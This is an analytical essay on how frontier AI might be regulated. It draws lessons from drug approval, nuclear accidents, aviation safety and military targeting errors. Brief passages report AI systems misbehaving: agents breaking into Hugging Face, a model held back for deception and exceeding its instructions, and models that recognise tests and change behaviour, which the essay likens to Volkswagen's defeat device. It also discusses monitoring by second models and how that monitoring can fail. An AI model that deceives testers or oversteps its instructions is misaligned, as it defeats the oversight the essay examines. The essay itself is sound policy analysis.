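In early May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a planned executive order on AI to the FDA. Görgen (2026) points out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out licences. Its only request was that companies give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch. President Trump still called off the signing after conversations with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks.

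In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump asks for at most 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A month later, the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

Several company heads want more than this. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Musk welcomed the idea. Within a week the administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Turan's *US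 government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block or reverse a release.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). A milder House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

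| Proposal | Who would judge the model | Compulsory? | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies, chiefly the NSA | No | None that the order specifies |
| Hassabis | A body that AI companies pay for, under government oversight | Not at first | No release in the US, once the tests are compulsory |
| Amodei | A federal agency | Yes | The government blocks or reverses the release |
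| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Yes | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release |
| Hinton | An independent authority | Yes | No release |

None of the last four had become law by early December 2026. In September the heads of the main companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes it uncertain whether any bill will pass.

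The American AI Security Act would repeat the weakness of the 1938 drug law by letting a developer release a model if the NSA missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. An NSA examiner apparently could not keep restarting the review period as Kelsey could. The bill also directs the NSA to look for abilities that people could misuse to carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model could pass this test and still behave badly when an honest customer used it. The body Hassabis proposes would also test for deception and the risks of AI agents.

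Critics of the June order object to its secrecy as well as its weakness. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the government will classify the tests that determine which models it examines, so outsiders can't see where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The former White House adviser Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary scheme works as a licence whose requirements nobody knows, including the officials who run it. This secrecy is a serious fault, but it is a reason to adopt a proper approval procedure, since a drug company can find out in advance what the FDA expects.

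Others oppose approval altogether. The analyst Alan al-Qareh says in Sky News Arabia's *FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي* that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date in six months. He adds that only the richest companies could afford a process costing a billion dollars. He would have companies buy insurance against the harm they cause, so that insurers have a reason to check the models. The objection about delay is strong against a copy of the FDA's full process but much weaker against a 30-day review. As for cost, Hassabis would exempt start-ups. Insurance may work well for frequent, moderate losses, but it is a poor answer to a catastrophe that no insurer could pay for, or to an injury that money can't repair, which is why Hinton brings up thalidomide.

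### Updates and new uses

Drug approval depends on each tablet being the same as the ones in the trial. In one respect, AI meets this condition better than medicine does. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so there can't be a bad batch like Coldrif's. An engineer can compare short digital fingerprints of two files to confirm that a company is running the one the regulator examined.

Everything around the weights changes, and so do the weights when the developer trains the model further. Libnanews' *AI* notes that a useful test has to specify which version the testers examined and under what conditions. The elixir is a close parallel, because Massengill kept a safe drug and changed only the liquid it was dissolved in. A bank that connects an approved model to its payment system may be making a similar change.

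The American AI Security Act would therefore require a new review after a substantial modification, but it is hard to decide which modifications are substantial. Sacks has said the June order should apply only to models with a marked leap in hacking ability, not to incremental versions, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. That would keep the number of reviews manageable, but people in 1937 would surely have called the elixir an incremental version of a proven drug.

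The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A maker can submit a plan that describes which updates it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those updates without applying again. This works for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, because doctors can determine which X-rays show tumours and count the program's mistakes after each update.

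Requiring proof of safety before sale works less well for a model that people use for almost anything. A drug's label lists what the drug is for. By common estimates, American doctors write about one prescription in five for some other purpose, but a doctor still decides whether to prescribe the drug to each patient. The developer of a general-purpose model could not list all its uses, which range from drafting letters to running a company's software.

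One reply is to approve uses instead of models. A hospital or a bank would need approval for a system that does a particular job, whichever model it uses. The FDA already regulates AI medical devices this way and has authorised more than a thousand. Approval by use gives the regulator a definite task to test and makes the deployer, who knows the setting, responsible for getting approval. But it covers only the uses that someone applies for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did something no regulator would have listed as a use, so the developer's model also needs its own test.

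### What a trial can measure

In a drug trial, researchers compare two groups of patients and count who gets better, who falls ill and who dies. AI testers can count an agent's mistakes in a similar way, and they can run thousands of tasks in a day without risking anyone's health. According to Entrepreneur, OpenAI held back a new model in the autumn of 2026 after its own tests showed that the model was deceptive and exceeded its instructions.

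Rare harms are harder to rule out by testing. If an agent completes 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. At ten million tasks a day, that would mean 1,000 serious failures daily. This calculation also depends on the test tasks being a fair sample of real ones. Drug companies try to recruit patients like those who will take the drug, but nobody knows in advance which tasks millions of customers will give an agent.

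Misuse is even harder to test in a trial, because researchers can't give a model to terrorists and count the attacks that follow. They can measure whether the model helps people with harmless tasks that require similar skills, then estimate how much more dangerous it would make someone who meant harm. That estimate depends on guesses about who will try to cause harm and what else would stop them.

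Hinton's standard of more good than harm is also harder to apply to AI models than to drugs. The patient who takes a drug usually receives both the benefit and the risk, so a doctor can weigh one against the other. An AI model may benefit its users while harming other people, and no trial can show how much benefit would justify that harm. A regulator could instead set fixed limits on particular dangers, as governments do for the crash safety of cars.

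### Products that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model can often recognise that it is, or may be, under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one model, tested before its release, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of whether it behaved as intended. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's report that some of its models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test.

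The results may still be useful despite the 96% figure. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. If it suspected a test just as often in real jobs, its suspicions wouldn't make the test any less representative. But the regulator can't tell from the test alone how differently the model behaves in real jobs.

Car regulators have dealt with a product like this. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them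 on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, so this was a stewardship failure, and in fact a fraud. The company pleaded guilty in an American court, and two of its employees went to prison. Other carmakers could respond to those penalties by leaving such software out. In an AI model, a tendency to cheat can emerge from training without anyone writing it, and it may be hard to remove. For example, training a model not to mention its suspicion that it is being tested might merely hide that suspicion from the testers. A developer would be in much the same position as Volkswagen only if it knew of the problem and concealed it from a regulator.

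The method that caught Volkswagen applies to AI better than the punishment does. European regulators now measure emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. Similarly, AI testers can use copies of real tasks instead of invented ones, and developers can monitor what a model does for customers. But an expert can find and read the instructions a car's software uses to detect a test, whereas nobody can yet reliably work out from a model's weights how it tells a test from real work.

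### Watching and recalling after release

If a trial can't establish in advance whether a model is safe, a regulator can ask for less proof at the start and more as use grows. A developer would first give the model to a few hundred customers who know the risks, limit it to tasks whose results someone can undo, and widen access if the records show no problems. This follows the stages of a drug trial and, unlike a laboratory test, shows how the model performs in real work. European law has a version of this in its regulatory sandboxes. Eguiluz and colleagues explain that developers use these to try out AI systems, supervised by officials who can suspend the trial.

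Monitoring continues after general release. A drug company learns of side effects mainly when a patient complains to a doctor and the doctor chooses to report it. An AI company that runs the model on its own machines can record every action an agent takes, so it could have much better information. It still has to find the bad actions among millions of harmless ones, and developers often use a second AI model for this. The AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. European rules already require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, according to Libnanews.

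A developer that hosts its own model can recall it much more easily than the elixir could be recalled, but one that has published the weights can't recall them at all. Hassabis would apply the same test to both kinds of model. But a regulator can't reverse the publication of weights, so it has good reason to demand stronger proof before approving it.

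## Accidents that come from the interaction of people and machines: nuclear power and aviation

A single ingredient made the elixir of 1937 deadly. In a system accident, several parts interact to do harm, and no single part has to fail badly. For example, a block of flats might have a fire alarm that unlocks the front door so that residents can escape. Someone burns toast, the alarm sounds, the door unlocks, and a passing thief walks in. The alarm and the lock worked as intended, and burning toast is hardly negligence, so it is difficult to say whether people or machines failed.

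The American sociologist Charles Perrow traced such accidents to two conditions in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see, like the link between the toaster and the front door. Tight coupling means that events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have little chance to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a class can wait a week if the lecturer is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because engineers know what could make it burst.

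Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however good its staff. Designers can check every part and many pairs of parts, but they can't check every group of three, because a plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million of them. Adding safety devices doesn't fully solve the problem, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

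### Three Mile Island

In the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, water in a sealed loop carried heat from the nuclear fuel to a second loop, whose steam drove a turbine. Fuel stays hot long after a reactor shuts down, so it must stay covered with water.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the second loop of one reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees American reactors, describes what followed. Pressure rose in the sealed loop, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, but the light on the panel showed only that the power holding the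 valve open had gone off.

The operators therefore did not know they were losing water. No instrument measured how much water covered the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop. When that level was high, the fuel was normally under water. The level was now high, and they had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the flow of emergency water. At one point 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, while a pump added only 50, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.

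Someone closed a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the first valve had stuck. By then, the top of the fuel was no longer under water. Part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and the NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received on average about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Under the two-way test, this was a shared failure, because any one of three changes would have prevented the damage: the valve closing, the light showing the valve's true position, or the operators leaving the emergency water alone. This helps only a little in choosing a remedy, because the next accident may combine different faults. The operators' mistake was also reasonable, since the light and the gauge both pointed to the same wrong conclusion.

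Some critics think Perrow made the accident look less preventable than it was. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the designer of both reactors, warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might repeat the mistake, but the company did not alert its other customers. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Three Mile Island was therefore an ordinary case of managers ignoring warnings. This is a strong objection to Perrow's main example, since it makes the accident more of a stewardship failure, but it is weaker against his general theory, because a warning is much easier to pick out after the accident than among the hundreds of memos that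 came before it.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd LaPorte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They chose air traffic control, a large electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where jets land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Most of the deck crew are very young and many leave each year, yet serious accidents were rare. This work led to what became known as high reliability theory.

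The researchers credited constant training, redundancy and attention to small faults. Several people watch each landing, and even the most junior sailor can stop the landings if they see something wrong. In one often-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day they honoured the sailor in a ceremony.

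Backups help only if they fail independently. If two pumps are each out of order 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be out only 0.01% of the time. But one maintenance mistake can disable both. At Three Mile Island, two backup lines should have supplied water when the main pumps stopped, but both were shut, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another has the same problem if similar training has left both with the same blind spots.

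The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) Sagan described many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots began to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. LaPorte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that such organisations were free of error.

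A clean safety record can be partly luck, as in a drug trial where nobody dies. American nuclear plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 16 years with about 94 reactors, there would still be a 5% chance of a record that clean. Comparing organisations that run the same equipment would give better evidence. High reliability theory predicts that those that train hardest and chase small faults will have far fewer serious accidents, while Perrow's theory predicts that good management will reduce simple accidents but do much less to prevent those that combine several faults.

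The two theories also make different predictions about AI. An AI agent with access to a company's email, payments and files, working alongside other agents, can set off chains of events that nobody planned, and each step may take only seconds. Perrow's theory predicts that even careful companies will have bad accidents with such agents, and that extra layers of monitoring will cause some of them. LaPorte's predicts that companies that investigate every small oddity will do much better than the rest. Nobody can test these predictions until companies report incidents in a comparable form.

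Software allows one remedy that both sides could accept. Operators can't postpone a reactor's heat, but a company can delay an agent's payments or deletions by an hour so that a person has time to cancel them. The delay loosens the coupling but makes the system somewhat slower.

### Inspection by competitors

After Three Mile Island, public support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46%, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science essay by Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath. The accident at one company's reactor hurt all the companies that owned reactors, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

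About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other companies. The team watches the crews at work and grades the plant. The chief executives of all the companies learn the grades, which are not made public. A poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of the others and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. INPO also circulates reports of faults, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches every plant.

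The institute worked alongside the NRC. For years it criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the company's directors to act, and its top executives left the following year. The NRC had also demanded better equipment and training after 1979, and it now keeps at least two inspectors at each plant. Since all these changes came at about the same time, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement in safety came from INPO.

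### An institute for AI companies

In September 2026, David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, proposed an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times. Victor treats learning about new risks and punishing firms that break rules as separate jobs of regulation, and the new body would do only the learning. It would start with a few big companies working in the United States and then expand. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, credits INPO with making reactors both safer and more profitable.

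The companies' shared interest in the worst performer carries over to AI fairly well, because a disaster at one AI company could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. The inspectors' expertise carries over less well. Victor conceded in a KPBS interview, *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, that nuclear power mainly offers lessons about operating a technology, while some of the risk from AI comes from inventing it. An engineer inspecting a reactor knows what a well-run one looks like, but no such standard exists for training a model more capable than any before it.

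Dario Amodei had made a related proposal the week before in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every leading AI company to accept "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the results. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Amodei also urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own, which is how the nuclear companies came to treat Three Mile Island. Victor thinks these evaluators would do a job similar to INPO's but would lack the independence the job requires.

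Anthropic has since tried the idea. In October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, desks and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risk, but it can remove confidential details, and METR can publicly object to what it removes.

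Trade secrets are the most serious obstacle to copying INPO. In 1979 most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without the plant losing any customers. AI companies compete directly, so they face the same dilemma as states that must reveal secrets to prove they are keeping a treaty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

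The companies have also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. That would protect secrets but make peer inspection much less useful. INPO's inspectors recognise bad habits at one plant because they have seen how other plants do the job. Testing a rival's finished model reveals less than watching its training. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal for such testing, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

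Qualified inspectors are scarce too, and few companies will lend their best engineers to a body that inspects rivals. Victor expects that enough top engineers care about safety to staff such a body if it pays well. Current numbers are small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic. He says Amodei's comparison with banks makes this clearer, because a large bank has teams of resident examiners.

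The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator who wants more work a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they examine. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the companies for future work. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has elsewhere proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which would deal with the problem if somebody other than the companies ran it.

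Victor worries most about the lack of a credible threat from the state. In nearly every successful case of self-regulation, Victor says, a government stood ready to do something the industry would like less. American electricity companies, for example, agreed on grid standards after a huge blackout in the north-east because they expected harsher rules otherwise. AI companies have less to fear. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the accord they signed at the White House in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord asks each company to hire an outside auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method.

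An inspectorate without such a threat could become a publicity exercise, or a cartel that uses safety as an excuse to hold back smaller rivals. Bhardwaj raises both dangers and concludes that private inspection works only with public authority behind it. The history of Peach Bottom supports this. Lawsuits could supply some of the missing pressure, as Victor notes, and Amodei now wants a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposal published at the end of November would make embedded evaluators compulsory and give the government the power to block models, which Amodei had already asked for. Until Congress passes a similar law, an AI version of INPO would have no regulator to back up its peer inspections.

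### How aviation learns from accidents

Aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

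The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes lessons from them. A pilot who promptly reports unintentionally breaking a rule can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

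When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s because an investigator may have to criticise the FAA. The board looks for causes and recommends changes but cannot punish anyone. American law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

One of its cases closely resembles Three Mile Island. In December 1978 a United crew preparing to land at Portland, Oregon, saw no light confirming that the landing gear had locked. The gear was down, but a sensor had broken. While the captain circled and worked on the problem, the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough. The board recommended teaching captains to listen and junior crew to speak up, and airlines around the world now train their crews this way. The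 lesson was about how people and instruments work together, so it applied to every type of aircraft.

Flying has become much safer. Eguiluz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal crash in the United States and Canada in 1959 at one in 25,000 departures. For 2025, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents in 33.1 million commercial jet departures worldwide. The count excludes the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, which killed 260 people, because an international study group had not yet been able to classify it.

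| | Fatal accidents per million departures | One in |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, 1959 | 40 | 25,000 |
| World, 2025, as Boeing counts | 0.09 | 11 million |
| World, 2025, including Air India | 0.12 | 8 million |

The rows do not cover the same places, and one crash can sharply raise a single year's figure. But the worldwide rate of fatal accidents also fell by 60% between the last two decades, so the improvement does not depend on one good year. Its causes are harder to separate. Boeing notes dramatic progress in the first decade of jet travel, before NASA had received any reports. Better engines and navigation must account for part of the fall, and Eguiluz and colleagues attribute much of it to stricter regulation.

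### Can AI companies learn the same way?

The aviation industry could learn from its failures because there were many, most were survivable, and someone recorded what happened. Of the 36 accidents in Boeing's list for 2025, 33 killed nobody. Aircraft designs also changed slowly. One aircraft on the list was 46 years old, so what investigators learn about an aircraft can protect its passengers for decades.

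AI systems produce plenty of failures to study, and developers that host their models can potentially keep excellent records of them. Agents that carry out ten million tasks a day complete as many tasks in four days as the world's jets make flights in a year. So far most failures have been survivable, although some people argue that we would not get a second try with a sufficiently capable AI.

Engineers have weaker reasons to report these failures than pilots have to report near misses. A pilot's report may prevent his own death, while an engineer who reports that an agent cheated may delay a product and embarrass an employer, with no agency like NASA to act as an intermediary. In the KPBS interview, Victor said news that some companies had ignored warnings from their staff especially alarmed him. A confidential reporting system for AI engineers would be cheap to set up and wouldn't require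 companies to show their models to competitors.

Above all, AI lacks a stable design. Developers replace their models every few months, and further training meant to remove one fault can change behaviour elsewhere, so lessons about how a particular model behaves may not apply to the next one. Lessons about a model's surroundings, such as which files an agent may open, who must approve a payment, or how to seal a test environment, should last longer. Like the training that followed the Portland crash, they do not depend on one design.

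Even in aviation, changing a familiar design has led to accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s. Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two of the new planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Older 737s had flown for half a century without that software, so their record gave no evidence about whether it was safe. A new AI model usually differs from the previous one by much more than the MAX differed from older 737s.

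## Military drones: who or what fails

Unlike an airliner, a weapon that kills people has not necessarily failed, because it may only have done the harm it was designed to do. Hoffmann notes that systems built to do harm sometimes do more than anyone intended, so weapons can still fail. A military drone fails when it harms the wrong people, such as civilians or allied troops, or when it harms anyone while outside lawful command.

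The word "drone" covers weapons that leave very different decisions to the machine. The American Reaper is an aircraft whose crew sits on the ground, sometimes thousands of miles away, watches video from its cameras and decides when to fire. With some small attack drones used in Ukraine, the pilot picks a target, such as a vehicle, on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, so it can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. The Israeli Harpy picks its own target. Its operators launch it towards an area, where it circles for hours and dives on any radar whose signal matches a type on its list of enemy radars.

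People decide to launch all of these weapons. But a Reaper's crew fires at a particular car, while the people who launch a Harpy know only the area and the type of target.

### A remotely piloted aircraft: Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces were expecting another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. They found one and followed it by drone for about eight hours. When it stopped in a courtyard, a Reaper's crew fired a missile at it and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the supposed explosives in the car were probably containers of water.

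General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, presented his review of the strike in November. He found no violation of law, and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). Once the analysts thought they had the right Corolla, they mistook a day of ordinary errands for preparation for an attack. The video also showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. He recommended giving someone in the room the job of questioning the identification.

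The strike was a stewardship failure by the two-way test. The aircraft, its cameras and the missile all worked, so a better-behaved drone would have killed the same people. A more careful organisation could have prevented the strike with the same drone.

Said considered the crew's conclusion wrong but not unreasonable given what they knew, which seems to count against this verdict. Perhaps no individual was negligent, but the test covers everyone responsible for the weapon, including the commanders who decided how a strike team should check its own beliefs. The remedy Said proposed already existed, since armies had long used "red teams" to argue against their own plans.

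### An automated defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system, not a drone, but it shows what can happen when a machine identifies the target and people have only seconds to disagree. Its computer classifies each object in the sky by features such as speed, height and path. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Both crew members died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

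The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes for the Tornado's loss. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working, and three other faults lay with the battery.

| Fault | What went wrong | What might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles of many kinds, and a descending jet matched them | Criteria based on the missiles Iraq might actually have |
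| Operator training | The US Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | Practice at recognising false alarms |
| Doctrine | A crew could fire in self-defence without a second opinion, and this one had no link to the wider network because its communications equipment hadn't arrived | A rule that an isolated battery must wait longer before firing |

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its course changed.

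In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights while Iraq had made only nine missile attacks. If the computer had misidentified just one allied flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be real and a hesitant crew might die. The Army kept rules suited to those conditions in a war where missile attacks were rare.

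The Tornado's loss was a shared failure, since either better classification or more careful commanders would probably have prevented it. The commanders' share is larger than the crew's, because the crew did much as the Army had taught them and had little information with which to contradict the computer.

The F/A-18 shootdown was closer to a system accident. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody ordered the battery to fire. An officer saw a missile alarm and told the crew to make the launchers ready. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready. The alarm was false, but the order was a sensible precaution, and automatic mode made sense against real missiles.

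John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its crews, like drivers relying on an autopilot, supervise poorly when they have little to do except watch. If so, adding a button for human approval would not have solved the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado could choose whether to fire, and they followed the computer's classification.

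### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In late May 2021, newspapers began to report that a drone might, for the first time, have hunted people down without orders. Their source was a March report by the UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Libya. The experts described fighting in 2020 in which forces allied with the Libyan government attacked General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. They listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, among the weapons used. They wrote that such weapons had a true "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning they could attack without a radio link to an operator.

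The experts established that Kargu-2s had reached Libya and that supplying them broke the embargo, but not that any Kargu-2 had killed anybody or selected a target by itself. Their sentence about the retreating troops covers remotely controlled aircraft as well as autonomous weapons, and the phrase about finding targets describes what the drone could do. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised autonomous functions, but its chief executive later said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

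The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot easily check, because the wreckage is the same whether the drone chose its own target or a pilot steered it. Only the drone's software settings and records could show the difference, and the UN experts published neither.

There is therefore no known failure to classify with the two-way test. If a Kargu-2 did attack Haftar's troops on its own, it may have hit the kind of target its operators wanted. It would have failed if it had hit a passing civilian or a soldier trying to surrender, since the laws of war protect both. A commander who launched it knowing that its software could not recognise surrender would share the blame.

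### AI in the choice of targets: Minab, 2026

In the most serious recent case, the AI was in the planning software, not the weapon. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry through interviews with officials who took part in it. The officials blamed a series of preventable errors, not one disastrous decision.

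The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, new walls and separate entrances. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a program not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

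The planners used Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

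Checking takes much longer. If each target had needed four hours of an analyst's time, 50 analysts would have taken two working weeks to check 1,000 targets. The White House's demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the time available, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Under American procedure, checking the underlying intelligence was also optional, and it is not clear whether anyone requested a check for Minab.

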